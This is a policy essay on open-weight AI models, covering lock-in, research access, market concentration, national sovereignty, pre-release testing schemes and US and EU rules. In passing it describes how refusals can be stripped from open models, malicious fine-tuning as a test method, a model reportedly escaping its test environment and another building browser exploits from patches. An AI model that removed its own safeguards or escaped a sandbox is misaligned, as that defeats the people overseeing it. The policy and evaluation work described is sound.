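Changing to a different model is harder. A business writes its instructions, tests and software around the behavior of one model, and if it has fine-tuned that model, it has to repeat the work on the next. Open weights therefore make a customer less dependent on the supplier, but not necessarily on the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) leaves to future research whether a firm's experience with one family of models makes it cheaper to adopt another or mainly ties the firm to the first.

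Most firms concentrate on one model. Demirer and colleagues found that in mid-2025 about half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90 per cent of their work. Large savings can still lead a firm to switch. Taboga mentions a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Many customers can't make much use of the control that open weights offer, because doing so takes chips, specialist staff and a way to check the model's work. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also want a supplier that will sign a contract and accept liability, which they don't get by downloading a model. They can pay a hosting company to provide those assurances, but then they depend on that company.

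### Outside research

Researchers who study how a model works internally need to read, and often change, the numbers inside it as it runs, but an ordinary API returns only the model's answers. A developer can also alter or retire a hosted model, and then outsiders can't repeat earlier experiments on it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for studying how models work, or for evaluating or comparing them. Better reported performance alone isn't a good reason to choose a closed model for research.

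A university may lack the machines or staff to run a large open model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a public research facility in the United States, helps by letting researchers examine the internal workings of widely used open models for free.

Tse and colleagues favour open release but acknowledge that weights alone don't let outsiders reproduce a model's training. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of the models scientists choose, adds that scientists may use open weights more without adopting other open science practices.

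It is also unclear how much additional research open models produce. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) found that research activity on GitHub, where programmers share code, rose after Meta released LLaMA. But it cautions against concluding that LLaMA caused the rise, because the whole field was busy at the time and researchers may have just switched from older open models to a better one.

Even so, the letter's claim about research is its best supported, because researchers need access to weights regardless of how customers or competitors behave. A closed developer could meet part of this need by giving the weights to selected researchers, but it would then be choosing who can examine its work.

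### What stays concentrated

The letter's signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Open models can provide alternatives, but NTIA points out that if enough businesses built on the same one, its faults would spread through all their products.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West raised a broader objection in a 2023 paper and later in *Nature*. They argued that publishing weights does not change who controls the main sources of power in the AI industry. Sarah Myers West restates the argument in *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, saying that outsiders know very little about the training data, the largest technology companies hold most of the computing power, and open weights allow little more than "tinkering at the edges". Volunteers who improve an open model may also be doing unpaid product development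 for the company that released it.

A business that replaces a closed model with an open one will often still pay one of a few large companies for the computing power to run it. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors in 2023, and three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. The five largest American technology firms spent 400 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in 2025.

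Within days of Kimi K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Large companies also have an advantage in reaching customers, since they can add a model to software people already use. Developers of closed models learn from customers' conversations and corrections, which the developer of an open model generally doesn't see when somebody else runs it.

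Taboga concludes that open models shift profits within the industry without eliminating them. In the days around Kimi K3's launch, shares in Z.ai fell by 35 per cent and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, by 17 per cent. Nvidia fell by less than 5 per cent and Alibaba by less than 1 per cent. This fits the idea that a new open model hurts specialised rivals most, because they have no income from chips, cloud services or online shopping. The evidence is weak, however, because companies were reporting earnings and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

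Supporters of open models often answer the concentration argument with the history of open-source software. The July letter begins with it, and Mark Zuckerberg has compared Meta's Llama models to Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) consider the comparison weak in *Open-Access AI*. Programmers can take an open-source project in a new direction, as Apple did when it built the core of its Mac operating system from free code. They can also send improvements back to the original project. Intel and AMD, for example, add code to Linux so that it works well on their chips.

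Nobel and colleagues argue that an outsider who has a model's weights but not its training data can't rebuild the model on a different design, or predict a change's effects well enough to offer the developer a reliable improvement. They doubt that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. When the developer releases a better model, people who adapted the old one have to start again. Open-source code doesn't always spread power either. Microsoft's Edge and Brave are both built on Chromium, Google's free browser code, which gives Google great influence over how the web develops.

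Their argument now looks a little too pessimistic about what people can do with weights, since further training of an existing base model was enough to make GLM-5.3 much better at hacking. But a rival that improved a published model this way would still depend on another company for the base.

The critique by Widder, Whittaker and West is also out of date in one respect. It was mainly about American technology giants using openness to strengthen their position, but the strongest open models now come from Moonshot and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. This has changed who can offer an advanced model, although Moonshot still needs other companies' computers to serve many of its users.

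The two sides partly agree. West thinks that models with open data and code as well as open weights are much better for security than "closed black boxes". To shift power, she also wants stronger competition law, the separation of cloud services from the companies' other businesses, and regulation like that for public utilities. The letter's signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power and shared training data, so they too accept that open weights aren't enough. They don't ask for limits on the large cloud companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all signatories.

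### Who gains from rules, and who gains from openness

Regulatory capture happens when regulation serves the industry it should control. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say safety rules for open models are an example. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that both would benefit if those models faced more scrutiny.

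A rule could protect large companies by being expensive to follow. If safety testing cost three million dollars per model, it would take about 1 per cent of Moonshot's annual revenue, which was roughly 300 million dollars in June 2026. Google would hardly notice the expense, while a university might give up. A rule could also require something that only closed developers can do, such as withdrawing a dangerous model after release. This would make open release illegal, even without mentioning it.

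The charge is plausible, but the public evidence for it is mostly about motive. Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those requirements. Anthropic's support may show sincere concern, since it would have had to obey the stricter rules too, but it could also have expected them to burden smaller competitors more. OpenAI's interests are mixed, since it sells closed models, publishes the open gpt-oss models and signed the July letter.

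Companies that support open models have financial interests too. A firm usually gains when products used alongside its own become cheaper. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so free models give it more potential customers. Cloud companies earn money by hosting whichever model a customer prefers. When Microsoft supported Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, despite its large investment in OpenAI, a spokesperson said that offering a choice of models would help Microsoft remain the "go-to cloud platform for AI work". Companies such as Together AI would have little to sell without open models, and start-ups that build applications want cheap models to build on.

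Developers that publish weights are usually pursuing a longer-term advantage too. Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate in *Competing for the Future of AI* that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the developer. Some economists who study the market also have ties to it. Nagle has a position at the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter, and Demirer's coauthors on the OpenRouter study include employees of Amazon and Microsoft.

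None of this shows that either side is wrong. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a developer can't revoke access to published weights or update their safeguards. Anthropic benefits if people accept this, but Nvidia and Microsoft concede, in a letter they signed, that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". OpenRouter publishes its prices, so anyone can check the economists' comparisons, regardless of who employs the economists.

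Knowing a company's interests helps readers notice what it leaves out. The July letter praises competition without mentioning Nvidia's share of the chip market. A developer of closed models that warns about the dangers of open ones has little reason to add that open models might force it to lower its prices.

### What a country gains from a model it can run itself

A government that runs an open model on its own computers can keep its citizens' data in the country and adapt the model to local languages. No foreign company or government can switch that copy off, whereas an American order took Claude Fable 5 away from its users in June 2026.

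The government can also partly change a model's politics. Chinese models often avoid subjects that the Chinese government censors, but anyone with a model's weights can train it to discuss them. Perplexity, an American search company, did this to DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. It is harder to be sure that a model has no other unwanted behaviour, because its developer chose the training data and rarely publishes it.

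Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that countries adopting them may exchange one form of dependence for another. A country can keep today's weights forever, but it relies on the developer, and on China's export policy, for the next version. It also needs chips, data centres and engineers. In 2025, Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI, a DeepSeek model running on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The government withdrew the announcement within a day, under pressure from the United States.

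Sharma compares open weights to the telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad with cheap state credit. In 2006 ZTE, a Chinese equipment maker, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so dependent on ZTE that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. In the United States, Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, but the approved costs rose to nearly $5 billion and the work is still unfinished.

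A model is much easier to replace than a telephone network, as Sharma acknowledges. Engineers can move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and a ministry that uses a Chinese model today could retrain on an American one within months. She worries that dependence may build up over time. In 2025 DeepSeek adopted a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it was released. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. If a country's engineers, software and fine-tuned models all depend on one family of Chinese models, switching to another will get harder every year.

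This is a forecast, and the evidence so far is mixed. OpenRouter's customers change models often, but they are mostly programmers using an online service that makes switching easy. A health ministry that has spent two years adapting and testing one model would probably find switching much harder.

American models can create the same problem. Nvidia helps governments build national AI systems, and Sharma notes that these deals may leave the governments dependent on Nvidia's chips. African projects of this kind already rely heavily on American cloud companies. The OECD expects countries without a strong AI industry to benefit from using AI but to receive little of the profit from developing it. Downloading a model does little to change this, since a country can use the weights without having the people and machines to produce the next ones.

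To limit the risk of relying on one country, developers of Southeast Asia's leading regional models have deliberately built on both American and Chinese base models. Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo now give governments more large models to choose from. But keeping a second option is expensive, because a government that wants to be able to switch quickly has to adapt and test at least two models for the same work.

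## Tests and conditions for deciding what to release

Most proposals fall between publishing every model and publishing none, and let the decision depend on the model. They differ in who decides, what the decision-maker measures, which results block release, and who has the burden of proof. The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are.

### Equal tests for open and closed models

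In late July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic hadn't signed the industry letter defending open weights, and some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

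Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, then use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. That danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and the worst case may be a model that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. His secondary fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they don't reliably do what their developers intend. He thinks open models may pose more of this second risk. But banning American businesses from using them wouldn't reduce it, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to run legitimate American businesses.

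Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on industrial-scale distillation. He also wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says that whether open models are more dangerous, and whether developers can reduce the danger, is "something that should emerge from testing". He adds that the tests would have to be global to work, so China's government would need to take part. He doesn't say who would run the tests or what result should block a release.

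Amodei agrees with much of the industry letter, including its claims about access and customer control, and even its position on distillation. The signatories want targeted legal and commercial remedies for unlawful distillation, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Amodei says he has the same approach in mind.

Amodei's disagreement with the letter on Microsoft's website is about safety. Its signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while a broad community can examine open models and develop safeguards for them. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop and help attackers more than defenders. His example is a model that helps someone quickly weaponise a virus that would take years to defend against.

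Some evidence supports the signatories. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a post by Thinking Machines, the American developer of the open model Inkling, credits open weights with several discoveries about how shallow refusals are. Researchers found, for example, that a model's refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of its answer, and that changing a single direction in its internal calculations can remove them. Such discoveries help developers design better safeguards for future models, but they also show people how to remove refusals from existing ones.

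### When a test amounts to a ban

Mike Masnick responded in Techdirt (2026) two days after Amodei's post. Masnick summarizes Amodei's position as opposing a ban on open models but wanting to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. He objects most to the crackdown on distillation, arguing that if tests catch dangerous capabilities however a model acquired them, the crackdown adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He accepts that safety testing is important, but thinks a legal requirement could become an expensive formality that only the largest companies can afford. He also thinks vetting technologies in advance has usually worked badly.

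Masnick's argument about distillation overlooks Amodei's main fear, which is a model that the Chinese army never releases. Tests before release wouldn't affect such a model, but slowing distillation might delay it. Masnick is right that the crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals. But his view of vetting is too sweeping, since governments check medicines and aircraft before sale and few people want them to stop.

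The cost of testing is a more serious concern, though an exemption for less capable models would spare most small developers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Amodei's position defensible in principle but notes that it also suits a well-funded developer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would favour closed ones and let other countries lead in open models.

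A testing law would amount to a ban on open models if none could pass, for example because it required them to keep refusing harmful requests after any amount of fine-tuning. Testing what a model can do without its refusals would be fairer, since a model too weak to help with a serious attack would pass.

Even this fairer test could eventually stop open release of the most capable models. If hacking ability comes with general ability, every sufficiently strong model will fail. Amodei could then say that testing had settled the question, while Masnick would probably call the result a ban. The important choice for a legislature is therefore the pass mark, which Amodei does not specify.

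### Testing the model that others could make

Customers use a closed model with the developer's filters in place, so it makes sense to test it that way. Developers of open models used to run similar tests, reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, objected that such tests measure only the released version, not what an attacker could turn it into.

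Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to make the most harmful version of the model it could, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating a threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, while letting it browse the web. For hacking, OpenAI trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

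The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both fields, OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology beyond what other open models allow.

Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biological know-how and troubleshooting. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A score below o3's is therefore reassuring only if o3 itself was safely below the dangerous level.

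OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its methods. METR (2025), a research non-profit, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. After reading the published paper, METR believed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed METR's six most urgent recommendations. One was to check whether the results were reliable on ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which scores had not exceeded the baseline. This is more outside scrutiny than most open models get, but OpenAI still chose the tests, set the threshold and decided which advice to follow.

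Thinking Machines followed a similar approach with Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. Before release, four outside organisations tested Inkling for problems including help with weapons, harm to vulnerable users and attempts by the model to deceive. The company also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, and found that the altered versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open models gave.

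Testing an altered version of a model matters even if nobody means harm. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models. If so, testing only the released version becomes more misleading as models grow.

Few developers test this thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND report by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), argues that most existing tests suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. It proposes four standards for "proportional evaluation" and compares them with what developers did for 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

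This finding is about developers' testing, so it doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. It suggests that a law requiring such tests would demand a big change from nearly every open developer. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the report, said in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk about the field's unsolved problems, that a realistic assessment has to include tampering by testers who have the weights. He added that researchers still aren't sure which tampering tests are best. A legislature that wrote today's methods into law might have to replace them soon.

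### What passing a test proves

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It released the model anyway, but only as a closed one.

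If developers had to prove a model was safe, they could publish almost nothing, but if governments had to prove it was dangerous, some dangerous models would get through. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test fails 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 safe ones. If developers may publish every model that passes, they will publish 83, including two dangerous ones.

Because nobody can recall an open model, the same testing error does more harm after an open release. This is a good reason to set a stricter pass mark for open models, even if closed models get the same test. But a stricter mark also fails more safe models. If ten models are dangerous, for example, catching nine of them might mean failing 30 safe ones.

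A test's result also depends on what kind of attacker the testers assume. A model that can't help a beginner in a weekend may still help a trained team over a year. Zhang proposes that testers describe the attacker before they start, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

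A beginner can download a version of an open model that an expert has already altered. Testers should therefore assume that an expert has altered the model, even when they are assessing what a beginner might do with it.

### Tiered release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) think a test should have more outcomes than publication or secrecy. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, they propose that the better a developer can demonstrate that its model is safe, the more open the model should be. Bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute would develop the thresholds and tests. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, which should publish only with credible evidence that it can manage the risks.

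Most models could probably remain fully open under this system. If a powerful model crossed a safety threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as researchers must apply for health data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

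Özcan and colleagues illustrate the need for common standards with an example from 2025. Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few restrictions. R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on an aggregate of general benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure the dangers that worried Anthropic. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous, but nobody could tell without a shared test.

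Restricted downloads can leak, as LLaMA did. Sandboxes are safer because the weights stay with the host, but researchers can do less in them.

### The framework of November 2026

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse and colleagues, gives developers a procedure for making such decisions. A developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what a well-resourced attacker could make it do. It then judges whether society could withstand the resulting harm. Red lines mark unacceptable outcomes, such as certain kinds of help with biological weapons, and yellow lines are early warnings. The developer puts the model in one of three zones:

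- **Green:** the developer publishes the weights, provided that likely altered versions are acceptable too.
- **Yellow:** the developer releases the model in stages or restricts access, for example by offering it through an API while testing continues.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release and reassesses the model.

An open model should enter the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or exclude attackers. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on hosts and repositories to limit the damage.

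Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.ai first let vetted security partners examine the model, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety tests. Z.ai helped write the framework, so this is partly a company's account of its own conduct. The framework is also voluntary and relies on overall judgement rather than a formula, so two developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer in a hurry to publish has a reason to choose the green zone.

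### An antitrust exemption in return for publication

*An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, an October 2026 paper from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, begins with the problem that American companies release open models irregularly. Developers can't plan around them, and many choose Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek instead. The leading American AI companies, for their part, want Congress to give them an antitrust safe harbour, a protection from competition law that would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models.

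The paper proposes that companies using the safe harbour be required to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those versions pass independent risk evaluations. In exchange for legal room to cooperate, the companies would give everyone else a regular supply of American open models.

Under most of the other proposals, a developer wants to publish its model and a test may stop it. Here, the developer may prefer to keep its model closed and be pleased if it fails the test. Evaluators would have to resist pressure in either direction, including from a company that exaggerated its own model's dangers. Congress would also have to define "capable", or companies could keep their promise by publishing weak models. The trade would not directly affect Moonshot or Z.ai, whose models the published ones are meant to compete with.

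### One model under three rules

The table compares the proposals.

| Rule | Who decides | What they measure | What blocks full release | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal testing | Not specified | Cyber, biological and alignment risks | A dangerous result, with no pass mark yet | Neither side in advance |
| Comparison with existing models | The developer | What an altered version adds to what open models can already do | A material increase in risk | The developer, but only to its own satisfaction |
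| Tiered release | The developer, using thresholds from safety institutes | Dangerous abilities and how well safeguards work | Too little evidence that the risks are manageable | The developer |
| November 2026 framework | The developer | Worst-case ability, likely attackers and society's defences | A yellow or red line | The developer |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Independent evaluators | The risk of the version due for release | A failed evaluation | The developer, which has promised to publish if the model passes |

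Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is good at cyberattacks and weak at biology. As released, it takes over a simulated company network in 4 of 20 attempts, because it usually refuses. After testers remove its refusals and train it further on hacking, it succeeds in 11 of 20. The best open model already available, altered in the same way, succeeds in 10. In biology, even the altered version does far worse than experts and no better than older open models.

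Suppose a regulator blocks any model that lets users succeed in 5 or more attempts. If it tests every model exactly as released, the open model passes, even though many people could soon have a version that lets them succeed in 11. If it tests the versions users could actually obtain, it blocks the open model, but it might still approve an equally capable closed model whose filters stopped nearly every attack. The regulator therefore has to test the two models differently to be equally strict about the danger they finally pose.

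A developer that compares the model with existing ones, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, would publish it. The difference between 11 and 10 successes could easily be luck. Even if the true success rates were 55 and 50 per cent, testers would need roughly 1,600 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Under the November 2026 framework, the model would probably be in the yellow zone. It adds little to what is already available, but it can do serious damage and many organisations have weak defences. The developer would give security firms access first and publish the weights later.

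The reassuring biology result doesn't change any of these conclusions, because weakness in one field doesn't make the model less dangerous in another. If the results were reversed, staged release would be much less useful, because a delay of a few weeks is too short to prepare defences against a virus.

Blocking the model that is strong at hacking would prevent little harm, since attackers already have something almost as good. Publishing it immediately would give defenders no time to prepare for whatever it does better. Staged release seems the best of the three, but only if defenders use the time.

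### Releasing after a delay

A security researcher who finds a flaw in software usually tells its maker privately and waits for a fix before announcing the flaw. Thinking Machines wants to release powerful models in a similar way. Defenders would first use the model through an API to find weaknesses in their systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it, and vetted safety researchers could examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights, so the company could see how people tried to misuse the model. Thinking Machines hasn't yet settled what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, or what should stop the process.

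Defenders often have a head start even without a deliberate delay, because closed models usually reach a given ability first. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These figures are for general ability, and the lag in hacking ability may differ.

Suppose that defenders with a comparable closed model fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each week. After 13 weeks, about 25 per cent of the flaws are left. If the open developer then delays release by two weeks, 21 per cent are left. A 13-week delay would leave about 6 per cent, but another developer might well publish an equally capable open model in that time, and the rest of the delay would protect nobody. If the new model is better at attacking than any closed model, defenders have no head start, and a deliberate delay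 is worth much more.

A software fix protects people only after they install it. GLM-5.3 built attacks from Firefox's fixes before users received them. The attacks needed only one click from the victim, and Epoch AI reports that they covered six releases of the browser. Delaying a model's release only until programmers finish their fixes could therefore leave users exposed while attackers can use those fixes to build attacks. The delay should last until most people have installed the fixes, which can take months for hospitals and factories with old equipment.

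A developer loses fairly little from a short delay, because it can sell access through an API while it waits. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3 for 11 days. A longer delay gives rivals time to publish first and attract the programmers who would have built on the model.

A fixed release date gives defenders a deadline and lets businesses plan, but it may arrive before the defenders are ready. Waiting until they are ready could delay the release indefinitely, because some organisations will never install the fixes, and a developer that would rather keep its model closed could always find a reason to wait.

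## What governments have decided

Z.ai and Moonshot chose to delay publishing their models' weights in 2026. The United States, the European Union and China all allow companies to publish the weights of powerful models, though each has considered or adopted rules that could make this harder. The three governments hope for different benefits from open models and have chosen to intervene at different points.

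### The American decision to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful AI models with public weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration received 332 responses to its request for comments and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The report considered restricting such models, promoting them, or monitoring them and preparing to act. It recommended monitoring because the evidence didn't show that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

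The study covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously help someone build weapons or attack computers, or that could escape human control. A model counted if people could easily modify it to do these things, even if its developer had trained it to refuse. This definition suits open models because users can remove the refusals.

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence first, by supporting research and, where appropriate, requiring audits and disclosures from developers of both open and closed models. Officials would then evaluate the evidence, partly by measuring how long open models take to match closed ones. A long lag would let them study a dangerous ability in a closed model before open models had it. They could restrict access if the danger was serious enough, but NTIA left the government to develop the thresholds for doing so. It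 also acknowledged that, without better monitoring, evidence of a danger might appear only after someone had released a model that posed it.

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are close to the monitoring NTIA had in mind, but they have no automatic consequences. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights four days after CAISI and its British counterpart reported that the model's safeguards were weak.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, endorsed open models more strongly than NTIA had. It said they were valuable to start-ups that don't want to depend on one supplier, to businesses and agencies with data they can't send to outsiders, and for academic research. It also predicted that some open models would become worldwide standards and said those models should be American. The plan let developers choose between open and closed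 release, but to support open models it proposed making computing power easier for start-ups and researchers to get. It also called for CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks, but set no level of danger at which a developer should keep a model's weights private.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

The administration's support for open models wavered after Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. It considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. MacCarthy writes that some officials hinted at imminent export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the discussion in Washington had by then turned to banning open models by country of origin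 and requiring labels that state it.

The main complaint behind these ideas was that Chinese companies had copied American models, but whether a model was copied is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A ban on distilled models would cover a harmless translation model trained on Claude's answers, but not a dangerous model developed without copying. A ban by country would cover all Chinese models, including weak ones, but no dangerous American models. Sanctions could hurt Moonshot by stopping American cloud companies from paying it a share of their revenue, but Moonshot would also lose one of its few reasons to satisfy American regulators.

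Officials also lacked an obvious legal power, although the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw two closed models. Cheung and Wang's claim that the United States has no legal tool for controlling model weights is therefore too broad. It is more accurate for published weights, which even the abandoned rule of January 2025 exempted. Two Chinese legal scholars wrote in June 2026 that American regulators would find it hard to block the spread of Chinese open models.

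Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association led a campaign against restrictions. The industry letter of 24 July was part of that campaign. MacCarthy thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but went too far, because it also seems to have won open models an exemption from safety review.

### A safety review without open models

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. MacCarthy reported in August that the resulting review apparently excludes open-weight models from both Chinese companies and American ones such as Meta and Reflection AI. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes the exclusion hard to confirm.

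The review is called voluntary, but a company that refuses to take part may face export controls or some other intervention. Developers of closed models are therefore under pressure to let the government test their models, even though they could withdraw them later. If MacCarthy is right that open models are excluded, their developers can skip the test and publish weights that nobody can recall. A company could then avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

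MacCarthy, who wants open and closed models to face the same tests, points out that open models can misbehave too. Security researchers reported that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, as some closed models have, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered instead of refusing, though this doesn't show that its instructions would have worked.

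The exclusion has some practical justification. The American government can't easily make Moonshot hand over an unreleased model, and a small American developer might struggle to wait 30 days. CAISI can also test open models without any framework, and it does. These reasons don't apply to Amazon or Meta, which could wait and would probably cooperate.

### State laws and bills in Congress

The most important American law on frontier models already in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The act defines deploying a model as making it available to others for purposes that include modifying and copying it, so uploading the weights counts as deployment. Developers must publish basic information about a model by the time they deploy it. Those with annual revenue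 above 500 million dollars must also publish their method for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessment of those risks for each new model.

The act accommodates open release. It requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, so it doesn't treat publication as a security failure. It also doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, whereas an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have. After supporters of open models objected, legislators limited that duty to copies the developer controls, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

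New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators revised it to follow California's act closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, rather than California's usual 15 days.

Few open models are likely to face the full set of Californian duties. Moonshot's annual revenue in June 2026 was below the threshold for large developers. Amazon's is far above it, but training Ergo probably took less computing power than the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations used in training as six times the number of training tokens times the number of weights the model uses per token. Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, so it would have needed about 300 trillion training tokens to pass the threshold, far more than developers have typically reported using.

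Three proposals in Congress would go further than the state laws, though none had passed by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If publishing weights counts as release, as it does in California, officials could stop a model before copies spread. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers might find it harder to predict what would get a model blocked.

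The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could examine an open model before its release, but only at companies under US jurisdiction. The draft would also make developers liable when a model takes unintended actions that harm third parties. This rule is fairly simple to apply to a hosted model. With an open model, a court would have to decide whether the developer is liable for harm caused by a copy that someone else altered and ran on their own computer. Developers that expected to be held liable in such cases might stop publishing capable models, even without a ban.

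### Europe's exemption and where it ends

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has an explicit exemption for open-source models. Article 53 requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to do four things:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- give information about the model to firms that build products on it
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
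- publish a summary of the content used for training

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from duties to keep technical documentation and give information to other firms. Those based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. Open-source developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, because published weights reveal little about what a model learned from.

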